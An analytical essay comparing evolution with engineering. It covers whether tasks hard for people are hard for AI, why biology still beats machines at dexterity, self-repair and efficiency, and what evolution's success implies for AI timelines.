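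His point still narrows the observation, because the programs of the 1970s could reason only within fixed rules. He also questions the explanation by suggesting that abstract reasoning may just be a use of abilities that animal brains had developed over hundreds of millions of years. If so, it isn't useful to call reasoning 100,000 years old. Moravec agreed that reasoning depends on older abilities, but he expected machines to manage the new part without them.

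### Partial tests

Several groups have recently compared which tasks are difficult for people and which are difficult for AI models, though none drew a fair sample of all tasks. In the most revealing comparison, Wang and colleagues gave 100 puzzles to people recruited online and to three leading AI models. There were 20 puzzles of each of five kinds: arithmetic, mazes, Sudoku, Minesweeper, and placing rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another. All were simple enough for both people and models to solve reliably, so the team measured difficulty by effort, using the median time to a correct answer for people and the median number of reasoning tokens for models.

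Within a family of puzzles, people and models tended to find the same puzzles hard, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Pooling all 100 puzzles made the correlations negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic took people the most effort and every model the least. Mazes took the models the most effort and people less than average.

The reversal fits Erdil's account well. He thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, so the same things should be hard for both, but differences in evolutionary history hide the correlation. Puzzles in one family draw on the same abilities, which share an evolutionary history, so the correlation appears. It disappears between families because some skills, such as finding a route, are older than others, such as arithmetic. But the pooled result rests on only five families, which the researchers picked, and arithmetic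 puzzles of this kind are plentiful in the text that models train on. Response time and token counts may also not measure the same thing.

Across broader sets of tasks, what is hard for people tends to be hard for models too. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares models with children on six cognitive tasks. Tasks that were harder for people were also harder for models, and the better models matched people more closely. The exceptions were vocabulary, where models did very well, and mentally rotating shapes, where they did very badly. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) covers long jobs on a computer. AI agents found 76 per cent of the jobs that people rated hard to be hard, but also 44 per cent of those that people rated easy, often because they required close timing between seeing and acting. In *CogToM* (2026), a test of understanding other people's thoughts, most tasks were about equally hard for models and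 people. On a few, models scored below 30 per cent although human experts agreed completely on the answers.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports the starkest gap between people and machines. It covers 17 kinds of visual task that require looking back and forth across a picture, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while the best of six leading models scored 10.6 per cent, or 9 questions out of 85. This is strong evidence that some visual tasks that are easy for people were still hard for machines in mid-2026. It is not strong evidence that easy tasks are generally hard for machines, because a test designed to find such gaps is useful only if models fail it.

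These results count against the popular rule, but a narrower pattern remains. Models lag most on spatial and visual tasks, as Moravec would have expected, but also on some social ones.

### A test that would settle it

A fair test needs a list of tasks that was not written by AI researchers. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, used the US Department of Labor's database of more than 19,000 tasks that people do in their jobs. He applied Erdil's theory by having three language models score each task on four factors, including how much human performance varies. Management and science scored as the easiest to automate, and construction and maintenance were among the hardest. These results show what the theory implies but do not test it, because Schaal did not measure whether AI could do any of the tasks, and the models' training data probably included discussion of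 Moravec's paradox.

To turn the list into a test, researchers would draw tasks from it at random and add unpaid everyday activities, such as dressing or recognising a friend. People with a fixed amount of practice and the best machines on a fixed budget would attempt each task. The correlation between their results across the whole sample would then show whether the popular rule holds. A historical version would be cheaper. The Department of Labor last revised an older catalogue of occupations in 1991, so its tasks cannot have been chosen with today's AI in mind. Historians of technology could take a random sample of them and record when, if ever, a machine first matched an ordinary worker at each one.

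To test the evolutionary explanation, biologists who do not know how well machines perform would rate each skill by its evolutionary age and its value to survival. Researchers would then check whether the ratings predict machine performance among tasks with similar amounts of training data and computing power. Otherwise, they could mistake a shortage of training data for an effect of evolution, since people rarely write down how they do physical tasks such as tying a shoelace.

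Handling objects may be the clearest case. The skill is old and valuable, and robots have little data on it, so both explanations predict that robots should be bad at it now. They differ on what happens as the data arrives. By the age of 20, a person has been awake for roughly 117,000 hours. Generalist's 270,000 hours of robot data already exceed that, although recordings often lack touch. If robots with comparable senses still handle things badly after many times a person's experience, then people have better ways of learning, as Erdil's account requires. If robots catch up with about as much experience as a person, the shortage of data was enough to explain the delay.

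## What gives evolution its advantage in these cases?

No machine copies itself, heals or uses its hands as well as an animal does, even though natural selection has no plan and cannot make a large change in one step. There are at least seven plausible explanations, and they have different implications for whether engineers will catch up. If evolution is ahead because cells build with single molecules, the gap may last a long time in robotics and never arise in software. If engineers lacked one ingredient, the gap may close within a decade of their getting it.

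### How living things are made

In *Cats' Paws and Catapults* (1998), the biologist Steven Vogel observes that our factories are usually much larger than their products, while nature's are much smaller, since microscopic cells build a whole whale. Inside cells, ribosomes about 25 millionths of a millimetre across make proteins by joining up to 20 amino acids a second, and many of these proteins then fold into shape by themselves.

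Because a body builds everything from molecules, fine detail takes few extra resources. A hand grows its touch receptors with the nerve fibres attached, whereas a robot builder has to make, mount and wire every sensor. Engineers work at a comparable scale in one industry, chipmaking. NVIDIA's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, but the plants that make such chips cost more than 10 billion dollars each and work on flat wafers of very pure silicon.

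Bodies also keep working while they grow. Cells respond to their neighbours, so parts adjust to each other without anyone specifying how they fit. When embryologists grafted an extra leg bud onto chick embryos, more motor neurons survived on that side to supply it. Use also affects growth, so the bones in a tennis player's racket arm become thicker than those in the other arm. An engineered part starts to wear on its first day because the process that made it has stopped. Growth also limits what bodies can be, because living tissue needs supplies at every stage. A living wheel would twist its own blood vessels, which is one reason no animal has wheels.

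Many body parts do several jobs. Feathers provide lift and keep a bird warm, and bones hold up the body and make blood cells. Once a part exists, selection favours any variant that gets a further use out of it. Engineers usually give each function its own part, as Cayley did with lift and thrust in the aeroplane, because they can then test and replace each part alone. Separate parts add weight and wiring, which matters most in small machines.

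Sharing also has drawbacks. The French biologist François Jacob described in his 1977 essay *Evolution and Tinkering* how lungs formed from a piece of a freshwater fish's gullet. Air and food still share a passage in the human throat, so people sometimes choke to death.

### How evolution searches

Selection tests many variants at once in the real world. A litre of dense bacterial culture holds about a trillion cells. The *E. coli* genome has 4.6 million letters, and each could change to any of three others, so there are about 14 million possible single-letter changes. At an error rate of one letter in a billion, one round of division produces each of these changes about 300 times. By comparison, the Wright brothers tested around 200 wings. Real-world testing also avoids simulator errors, such as modelling friction incorrectly.

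Large animals get far fewer trials than bacteria. People are born with about 60 new mutations each, and the human genome has some 9 billion possible single-letter changes. A population with 10,000 births per generation would need about 15,000 generations to produce that many mutations. The number of trials therefore explains much more about evolution in bacteria than in apes.

Time may explain some of evolution's advantage, but it can't explain all of it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that people are much smarter than evolution, but only a tiny fraction of humanity has worked on cameras, for about a century, while evolution had billions of years to work on eyes and everything else. Yet photosynthesis has had more than two billion years to evolve, and solar panels still turn far more of the sunlight that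 reaches them into usable energy. In many plants, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide takes up oxygen instead in roughly a quarter of its reactions. Natural selection can refine a design for a long time and still not escape a local optimum.

Selection also keeps a design that works whether or not anyone knows why. Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer who uses whatever is lying around, unlike an engineer, who has a plan and gets materials to suit it. He meant this largely as a point about evolution's limits. He likened the way newer parts of the human brain grew on top of older ones to adding a jet engine to a horse cart. He thought engineers come closer to the best their technology allows.

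Evolution can exploit effects that an engineer doesn't know about. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a computer version of natural selection to configure a chip, scoring each candidate circuit on the real hardware. After several thousand generations, the chip could tell a low tone from a high one, even though it had no clock to time them. Some of its cells had no connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. It also did worse on a different part of the chip and outside a narrow range of temperatures. Engineers generally avoid designs they can't explain, because they need to know when a design will fail.

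### What engineers lacked or did not want

Sometimes engineers understand most of a problem but lack one ingredient. Kokotajlo argues that flight was such a case, because people flew soon after engines approached the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Evolution has prerequisites too, but we tend to ignore the time it took to produce them. We date the evolution of flight from animals that already had lungs and strong limbs, but we date its invention from Leonardo, who had no engine. In such cases engineers should catch up quickly once they get the missing ingredient, as they did in image recognition when researchers got graphics chips and labelled photographs.

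Engineers may also want different properties. An organism has to make its own parts, while a company can buy them. Vogel notes that people design mostly for stiffness, while natural structures are adapted mostly for strength. For example, few people would want to walk on a floor that bent like a branch, even if it never broke.

The same may be true of energy. A commenter on *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers* argues that it wouldn't matter if a computer used 10,000 times as much power as a brain, since the electricity would still cost less than the local minimum wage. But such a computer would use 200 kilowatts, which at ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs 20 dollars an hour, more than most minimum wages. The argument does hold for a computer that uses a few hundred times the brain's power.

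### Testing the causes

We can distinguish inability from lack of interest by looking for people who badly wanted a capability, had money to spend on it and still failed. The ratings in this table are judgements, because we can't rerun history with one cause removed.

| Cause | Self-copying | Self-repair | Flight | Brain's energy efficiency | Dexterity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building from molecules | Main cause | Large | Large at insect size | Large | Large |
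| Growth and renewal | Large | Main cause | Small | Some | Some |
| Parts with several functions | Some | Some | Large at insect size | Main cause | Some |
| Many trials in the real world | Small | Small | Small | Some | Main cause |
| No need to understand the design | Some | Some | Small | Some | Large |
| Missing prerequisite | None known | None known | Main cause before 1903 | Some | Perhaps touch data |
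| Engineers wanting something else | Large for factories, none for synthetic cells | Large for cheap goods | Large for big aircraft | Large until recently | Small |
| Failure of ability or of demand? | Ability, plus demand for factories | Mostly ability | Ability at insect size | Both | Ability |

Cells can copy themselves mainly because one kind of machine, the ribosome, makes all their proteins, including its own. A factory would need thousands of different machines to make all its own parts. Manufacturers have little reason to want a self-copying factory, but researchers building synthetic cells do want self-copying and still have to supply the ribosomes themselves.

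Bodies heal using the same growth processes that built them. Engineers mostly don't know how to build machines that repair themselves, though for some products, such as toasters, nobody funds self-repair because replacement is cheaper. Surgeons have to operate to replace a pacemaker when its battery runs down, and satellite operators usually abandon a satellite when a vital part fails. Both would pay a great deal for equipment that repaired itself.

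Human flight was delayed mostly by the wait for an engine. Airlines don't need airliners that can perch, so they have no reason to copy birds any further. Builders of insect-sized aircraft do want longer flights, but their batteries and artificial muscles aren't yet good enough.

The brain is efficient largely because each synapse stores the number it uses, which saves the energy of fetching it from elsewhere. Chip designers favored speed and flexibility over efficiency, which they could do because electricity was cheap. AI companies now care about energy, and arithmetic on chips is approaching the brain's efficiency, which suggests that engineers lagged partly because there was little demand for efficiency. They still couldn't build a robot that carries a brain-sized memory and runs it on a battery.

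Dexterity is the clearest case where engineers lack the ability rather than the incentive, since companies would save a lot on wages if robots had good hands. Animals tested their grip on real objects over millions of generations, and each animal practises for years. Engineers cannot yet simulate contact well enough to replace those trials. Living fingertips are also soft, so small errors of position matter less. If robots improve rapidly once they have enough data on touch, dexterity will turn out to be another case where engineers were missing a prerequisite.

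### Is the gap the same size everywhere?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano informally compared machines with their living counterparts and was surprised at how similar the gaps were across fields, having expected larger differences. If the causes differ this much, the gap should vary more widely than he found. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) drew on his work to estimate how much computing an AI would need to have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution.

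Christiano compared machines with organs by how much energy or mass each needs for a given level of performance. To compare the cost of making them, he converted a machine's price into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and compared that with the energy in the organ's tissue. For solar panels and fuel plants, his second measure was payback time, which is how long a device takes to collect or store as much energy as went into making it. He concluded that machines are typically 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than their biological counterparts, and that the cost of making them adds a further factor of 100 to 10,000.

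| Comparison | Performance of the machine | Cost of making it, or payback |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine and kidney | 1,000 times worse | About 10,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart and heart | 10–100 times worse | Not estimated |
| Solar panel and leaf | 10 times better | 10,000 times worse |
| Plant that turns electricity into liquid gas, and liver storing fat | Not estimated | 100 times worse in his summary, over 1,000 in his workings |
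| V100, a 2017 AI chip, and brain | 10–100 times worse | 10,000 times worse in his summary, 100,000 in his workings |
| Camera sensor and eye | 1,000–10,000 times worse | About 1,000,000 times worse |
| Robot and animal movement | 100 times worse | Not estimated |

The larger gap in manufacture fits the molecular explanation. By Christiano's figures, making a kilogram of tissue takes about 1 kilowatt-hour, and making a kilogram of industrial material takes between 1 and 20. Engineers therefore do fairly well on bulk material but fall far behind on fine internal structure.

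Several of the ratios are shaky, however. He guessed from a kidney's weight that it uses about half a watt, but physiologists put the pair at around 6 watts. That cuts the dialysis gap from roughly 300 to 30. But standard dialysis replaces only about a tenth of normal kidney function, and correcting for that raises the gap to 300 again. The two errors cancel out, so the original estimate still holds.

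Using prices in place of energy also inflates the gap, as he acknowledged. By that method, a solar panel that costs a dollar per watt would take 4,000 days to generate the energy used to make it. Studies that add up that energy directly find that it takes about a year, which shrinks the gap with plants by a factor of about ten.

No calculation supports the figure for movement, and it looks far too high because a current humanoid robot uses only two to five times as much energy as a person or animal of the same weight.

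Christiano's own ratios do not look very constant. On performance alone, they range from 10 times better than nature to 10,000 times worse. The sample also leaves out some of the worst cases, which makes the remaining gaps look more alike. Christiano points out that an artificial organ 100 times less efficient than the real one would often be useless as an implant, so few people try to build one and there is nothing to measure.

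Critics of Cotra's forecast say that the idea of a constant gap rests on one eight-page document, which does not explain its choice of measures clearly enough for someone else to repeat the exercise. They suggested checking whether engineers have closed the gap at about the same speed in every field, as they should have if it is the same in every field at any given date. Christiano's own notes suggest they have not. He has computers gaining on the brain by a factor of ten about every five years, while no camera sensor from the five years after 2003 clearly beat the best one from that year.

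Evolution and engineering are both searches. If both are still far from the physical limits and are optimising the same measure, the gap between their results might be constant because it depends only on how much searching each has done. These conditions don't always hold. Solar panels are within a factor of two of the limit for their type, and natural selection never acted on the price of an organ in dollars.

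The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this approach. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he argues that telescopes and eyes form images in a similar way but differ by so many orders of magnitude that comparing them is pointless, and he sees no reason why AI should be different. The review adds its own example of a badly chosen measure, a Victorian scientist who expects people to reach space once their ships are as big as the Moon.

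A larger sample would help. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 problems that both evolution and engineers have worked on, from jumping to producing light. AI Impacts planned to record how long engineers took to go from half of nature's performance to matching it and then doubling it, but the page reports no results. One extra aircraft reversed the result of AI Impacts' flight study, so a few examples per field will not support firm conclusions.

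Cotra's forecast added about two orders of magnitude because engineered devices tend to be worse than their natural counterparts, then took one off because a useful AI would not need every human ability. That left a model ten times the size of the brain. *Forecasting transformative AI*, by Karnofsky, describes the factor of ten as an allowance for digital brains being less efficient than ours. An error by a factor of ten or a hundred here is small compared with the range of the forecast's estimates of the computing needed for training, which spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

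### Which causes also apply to software?

Living things benefit from growing and from being built from molecules, but software needs neither because it has no parts to manufacture, doesn't wear out, and can be copied in seconds or restored from a backup. Combining several functions in one part also mostly helps physical things, because it saves weight and wiring. It affects software indirectly, since a program with a brain-sized memory has to run on chips that use energy to move data.

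The economic reason for not building self-copying factories doesn't apply to software, since copying a program costs almost nothing. But developers may prefer a reliable tool for one job to a program that can do many, so a lack of demand could slow the development of some kinds of software.

Anyone who writes programs by hand has to understand the design, which is a serious handicap because people cannot write down the steps by which they recognise a face. Training avoids this problem. Karnofsky describes it as trial and error that replaces step-by-step instructions. Developers keep the networks that work even when they cannot explain them, much as natural selection keeps traits that work. But training takes a great deal of computing power and many examples, and a shortage of either can hold back software, as the lack of a suitable engine held back flight.

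The number of trials matters for software whenever a computer can't check the answer automatically. A program can play millions of games of chess in a day because the rules determine who won. Astral Codex Ten contrasts a slot machine, which shows the result in a second, with starting a company, where the result might take ten years.

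## Does evolution's success show that engineers can build intelligence?

The evolutionary argument for AI claims that engineers can build minds, because natural selection did, and that they will do so soon. The engineering record on self-copying, flight and robot hands gives real reason to doubt that they will do it soon, but almost no reason to doubt that they can.

### Two versions of the argument

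Moravec argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that evolution and engineering face the same search problem. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, so a device with 20 parts, each of which could be any of ten kinds, has 10²⁰ possible combinations. Designers cope by working in stages. If they split the 20 parts into four groups of five, each group has 100,000 combinations, and testing the groups separately takes only 400,000 trials. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design, but designers can find it. Natural selection also has to work in stages, so Moravec inferred that designing something as good as a natural product is "not an impossibly difficult task" and that we should not expect to find anything in the living world that is too difficult for our technology to build.

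Engineers cannot yet build a bacterium, so evolution's success does not show that present technology can match what evolution has produced. At most, it shows that later technology could, and it gives no idea of how long we would have to wait. Evolution also works with proteins and cells, while engineers start from steel and silicon, so a design that is one step away for a cell can be many steps away for a factory, and vice versa.

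Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, judged the difficulty of intelligence by how long each stage of its evolution took. He counted about 300 million years from the first neuron to worms, a similar time from worms to simple vertebrates, and another 300 million from simple vertebrates to humans. Technology had gone from electronic switches in 1920 to computers in 1950. He expected "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980 and, after another 30 years, "truly smart machines by 2010". In 2010, machines still could not reliably recognise objects in photographs.

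In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument's premises explicitly. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. He concluded that there will be AI before long unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. He linked evolution to engineering by arguing that evolution has no forethought, so people should be able to use their intelligence to do the same thing much faster.

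David Chalmers anticipated the objection that evolution needed an impossibly complex history or enormous luck, so he specified that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". A critic who appeals to luck is therefore disputing what evolution did rather than what engineers can do. Chalmers also admitted that every path to AI had proved "surprisingly difficult to date". He thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100 but would have been surprised to see it before about 2040.

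Chalmers later became less confident in the evolutionary argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he answered 26 commentaries and concluded that doubts about complexity and observer effects were strong enough to give the argument "a secondary role". He preferred an argument based on copying the brain in a computer.

### Shulman and Bostrom's premises

Shulman and Bostrom split the reasoning into smaller steps:

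1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, engineers will not find human-level machine intelligence extremely difficult.
4. If they do not find it extremely difficult, they will probably build it before too long.
5. So engineers will build it before long.

They use "non-hard" to mean that human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life, as opposed to only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Most of their paper concerns premise 2, because the observer selection effect means we can't infer it directly from our own existence.

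They also consider a version that doesn't rely on engineers' ingenuity, in which people rerun evolution on computers. To estimate the computing needed, they give each of 10¹⁹ insects a fruit fly's 100,000 neurons, for a total of 10²⁴ neurons, then multiply by ten to allow for other animals. Simulating a billion years of that many neurons in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. Their inputs seem to put the lower end nearer 10³⁴. A 100-megawatt site full of Rubin chips reaches about 10²⁰ operations per second at its peak.

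A planned search could need far less computation than a full simulation of evolution, because much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences against parasites. Shulman and Bostrom cannot say whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Using physical robots instead of simulated animals would be slower, because the robots would have to survive and reproduce in the wild. Repeating the important developments at that pace might take millions of years.

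The history of flight suggests that engineers may not need to repeat evolution. In Kokotajlo's imagined debate about aeroplanes, the doubter suggests that inventors may have to breed flying machines, adjusting the blueprints after each generation crashes. Inventors built aeroplanes without doing this. But the argument then depends on premise 3, the step from evolution to engineers.

### From evolution to engineers

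Shulman and Bostrom suggest that we might expect engineers to solve a problem evolution solved because we are optimistic about human problem-solving, or about AI researchers in particular. They insist that the evidence for this optimism has to come from outside the evolutionary argument, because otherwise the argument would be partly circular. Too much optimism also makes the argument unnecessary, because if engineers are clever enough to solve even problems that were extremely difficult for evolution, it doesn't matter how intelligence evolved.

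Difficulty for evolution and difficulty for engineers are also on very different scales. A trait can count as non-hard for evolution even if a whole planet of organisms took several billion years to produce it. Engineers number at most a few million and, on the timescales Moravec had in mind, have a few decades. Their foresight must help a lot, but we can't measure how much from the evolutionary record.

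One way to test whether evolution's success shows that engineers can succeed is to look at capabilities other than intelligence. A clear counterexample would be a capability that evolution found easily and engineers find extremely difficult. Self-copying is extremely difficult for engineers, but selection could not have produced the first copier. Handling objects is a better example. Primates' hands, elephants' trunks and octopuses' arms evolved separately, and a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Engineers have worked on robot handling since the early 1970s and are still far behind animals.

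This shows that ease for evolution does not guarantee quick success for engineers. Whether it counts against the conclusion depends on what "before long" means. It is direct evidence against promises of results within a few decades, such as Moravec's, but very little evidence against Chalmers's "within centuries". Von Neumann's scheme for a self-copying machine is about 80 years old and work on robot handling is about 55, so engineers have had less time for either than they took to achieve flight.

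Flight mostly tests premise 4. In hindsight it wasn't extremely difficult, but it still had to wait centuries for a suitable engine.

These delays don't make the capabilities any less possible. Bacteria prove that matter can copy itself, and hands prove that a physical device can tie a shoelace. But engineers may still fail to build something that physics allows. If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* discusses the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 calculation that all the world's books would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch wide. More than six decades later, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card is almost five times as wide as that cube and holds 1/57 of the information. Physical possibility "is no proof that engineers will be able to do it". A living example also proves only that its own materials work. Brains show that living neurons can produce intelligence,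 but it takes a further argument to show that chips can.

### Going round evolution's difficulties

Some optimists argue that even if intelligence was very hard for evolution to produce, it may not be hard to engineer, because a designer can take routes that evolution cannot. An early version of this argument appears in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a file from a directory with the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. Moravec's draft had apparently argued for neural networks on the grounds that animals have them. The comments object that animals' mechanisms all had to evolve, and "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution".

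Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that designers can take larger steps than selection because they partly understand what they are changing, which makes inventions like wheels and solid metal frames possible. Engineers can also skip some of the problems evolution had to solve. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computers run on electricity, so AI developers don't have to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, which may have taken up much of selection's effort. Evolution may also have become stuck with an early type of nervous system that kept out better ones, whereas engineers are better at abandoning a dead end.

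These are good reasons not to despair if intelligence turns out to have been hard to evolve, but they don't help if it was easy, because then there was no evolutionary obstacle for engineers to avoid. Any difficulty they met would come from their own materials, tools or lack of understanding. Flight, handling objects and self-repair show that such difficulties can be serious even where evolution had little trouble getting started. The ability to make large design changes at once is also of limited use to engineers who don't know which design to aim for.

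The two optimistic arguments weaken each other, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that intelligence is equally likely to have been easy or hard for evolution to produce, and that engineers have a 60 per cent chance of building it soon if it was easy and 20 per cent if it was hard. Their overall chance is then 40 per cent. If new fossils or brain studies made us 90 per cent sure that it was easy, their chance would rise to 56 per cent.

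Suppose we become convinced that engineers can avoid most of the difficulties evolution faced, and we raise the 20 per cent to 50. Their overall chance of success then starts at 55 per cent, and the same biological evidence raises it only to 59. The more confident we are that engineers can avoid those difficulties, the less our estimate depends on whether evolution succeeded easily.

### Where intelligence might belong

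Intelligence may have been easy or hard for evolution to produce, and it may be easy or hard for engineers, which gives four possible cases. The evolutionary argument works as intended only if intelligence is easy for both, as forming an image is. Engineers should then succeed within decades of having adequate tools, probably by several different methods, because workable designs would be common.

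If intelligence was easy for evolution but is hard for engineers, evolution's success shows that intelligence is possible but gives very little indication of when engineers will build it. The reason engineers struggle then matters more than the fact that they do. If they lack one ingredient, as they did with flight, progress may look hopeless until shortly before they succeed. If they lack many, as with self-repair, we should expect slow improvement and no sudden breakthrough.

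Intelligence might instead be like the solid metal frame, which evolution never produced but metalworkers make routinely. AI could then arrive soon, though not for the reason the evolutionary argument gives. Such a system would probably work quite differently from a brain, since a method close to the brain's would probably be similarly improbable. Slow progress in imitating brains would therefore be poor evidence that AI was far away.

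The worst case for engineers is that intelligence was hard for evolution to produce and no easier route exists. In that case, our existence owes a lot to luck, and building intelligence from first principles could take centuries. Copying a brain would then be the most promising option, because it doesn't require repeating the improbable search that produced the original.

Evolution's success may be better evidence that engineers can build some of the abilities that make up intelligence than others. Slides by Shulman give three possible explanations for why octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved to be clever from a worm-like common ancestor. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. Cleverness like a crow's may be easy to evolve, while the step from there to human intelligence is hard. Or the common ancestor may, by luck, already have had an unusually extensible type of brain.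 If the second explanation is right, engineers could build something like a crow's mind and then get stuck, or they could already have bypassed the hard step with programs that a crow has no use for.

If some capabilities are harder to engineer than others, a strict definition of success won't be met until engineers match the hardest one it includes. Shulman and Bostrom define "human-level" as matching or exceeding people in virtually all domains of interest. If reasoning takes engineers 70 years, vision 50 and handling objects 120, a machine that meets this standard will take 120 years. By then it would be far better than people at many things, as software already was when they wrote in 2012. Someone who needs only the reasoning could have it 50 years earlier.

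### A base rate from other capabilities

We can also judge the inference from evolution's success to engineers' success by looking at how often engineers have matched what evolution produced. The table below gives eight examples. A capability counts as matched if a machine has equalled animals or people on at least one measure that matters for its use. The starting dates are rough.

| Capability | Serious attempts began | Matched | Years |
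|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a lasting image | About 1800 | 1839 | About 40 |
| Flying, at any size | 1480s | 1903 | About 420 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 1966 | 2015 | 49 |
| Walking on ordinary paths | 1960s | 2022 | About 55 |
| Copying itself | 1940s | No | About 80 so far |
| Handling varied objects | Early 1970s | No | About 55 so far |
| Repairing itself | By 2001 | No | At least 25 so far |
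| Flying unaided at insect size | 2000s | No | About 20 so far |

Engineers have matched four of the eight, a base rate of 50 per cent. It would be easy to conclude that they have about an even chance with intelligence, but the figure depends heavily on what we count:

| Change to the list | Matched | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original eight | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Leave out self-copying, which evolution may have found hard | 4 of 7 | 57% |
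| Also treat insect-sized flight as part of flight | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Also add jumping, producing light, locating things by echo and signalling over a distance | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| The original eight, plus a kidney, a heart, an immune system and growth from a single cell | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| The original eight, scored on energy use | 2 of 8 | 25% |

The last row reclassifies image-forming and walking as unmatched, because camera sensors and walking robots use more energy than eyes and legs for similar results. The estimate has moved from 25 to 80 per cent without any new fact about engineering, and dividing the capabilities further would move it again. For example, AI Impacts lists turning, hovering, taking off and landing among the other measures of flight it could have used, and counting each separately could add several successes or failures.

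Even if the eight capabilities were a random sample, four successes would give a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 16 to 84 per cent for the success rate. The list is also not random, because people who study the limits of engineering collect striking failures and overlook what engineers matched long ago, such as making light.

Timing makes the figure still less certain. If "before long" means within a century of the first serious attempt, engineers succeeded in time in three cases and took too long with flight. The other four attempts have not succeeded yet but are less than a century old. The success rate at a century will therefore be between 3 of 8 and 7 of 8, or 38 and 88 per cent. Dating the first serious attempt at flight to the 1890s, when Lilienthal was gliding, would make flight a success too.

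Engineers have often failed to match evolved capabilities and often succeeded, so the base rate can still rule out the extreme views that a natural example nearly guarantees quick success or that it is no evidence at all. A more precise estimate requires looking at how intelligence differs from the other capabilities.

### Reasons to expect intelligence to be easier

Evolution gives engineers a working example to study, but an example helps most once someone knows which of its features matter. According to *brains planes blimps and algorithms*, the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds and helped to develop simple models of lift to explain how they fly. Convolutional networks similarly drew on research on cats and monkeys. Leonardo also studied birds, but he copied the wrong feature when he made his wings flap. Biologists can take bacteria apart and roboticists can examine human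 hands, yet engineers still struggle to match either.

Chalmers prefers an argument that doesn't depend on how likely intelligence was to evolve. The brain is a machine, he argues, so we will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation will behave intelligently. He expects very good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allows another century for the remaining details inside neurons and the brain's overall layout, and a third for a body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". They support a forecast of AI within centuries, but not within decades.

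Tools also improve, so future delays may be shorter than past ones. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) argued that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware, and predicted cheap machines with enough power to match a brain in the 2020s. He was roughly right about the power, since a single H100 falls within the usual range of estimates for the brain, although it isn't cheap. His forecasts of what machines would do with that power were less reliable. In 1991, he expected that another decade of faster computers would allow robots to see and move like reptiles, but no robot of 2001 could do what a lizard does. Better tools shorten a delay only if they supply what was missing, and faster chips could not supply the touch data that robot hands need.

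The most important difference is that software has no body to build, so we can learn little about AI from engineers' clearest failures, self-copying and self-repair. Of the original eight capabilities, only object recognition is purely information processing, and engineers matched it. That success is encouraging, but one case is too few to support any forecast.

Dexterity is harder to dismiss, because robots also lack the realistic practice that animals get. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that AI needs anything similar, and think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably work better than an imitation of nature. If they are right, engineers building intelligence will avoid the main obstacle that has held back robot hands, but they will face some of the same delay if a generally competent mind needs long practice with real objects and people.

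## Was general intelligence easy for evolution?

Animals that learn flexibly and solve unfamiliar problems have evolved several times from ancestors with very simple nervous systems, so this part of general intelligence was probably easy to evolve, at least for animals that already had neurons. Human-level reasoning appeared only once, along with cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what earlier ones knew. Because of the observer selection effect, we would find at least one such case however unlikely it was. Evidence of how likely it was has to come from brains, fossils and dates, and the strength of that evidence depends partly on an unsettled question in philosophy.

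Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, separates the two abilities in the same way. She argues that life on other planets may well produce good problem-solvers that learn, use tools and predict how others will behave, but probably not minds like ours.

### Clever animals

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. According to Shulman and Bostrom, it was a tiny wormlike creature that was also an ancestor of earthworms. Octopuses now have about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in their arms. In a 1992 experiment in Naples, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained octopuses to attack either a red or a white ball while untrained ones watched. The watchers then mostly attacked the ball of the same color, and learned faster than the trained octopuses had. In 2009, biologists reported that octopuses in Indonesia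 carry halved coconut shells across the open seabed and later assemble them into a shelter. The shells don't protect the octopus while it carries them, so it benefits only later.

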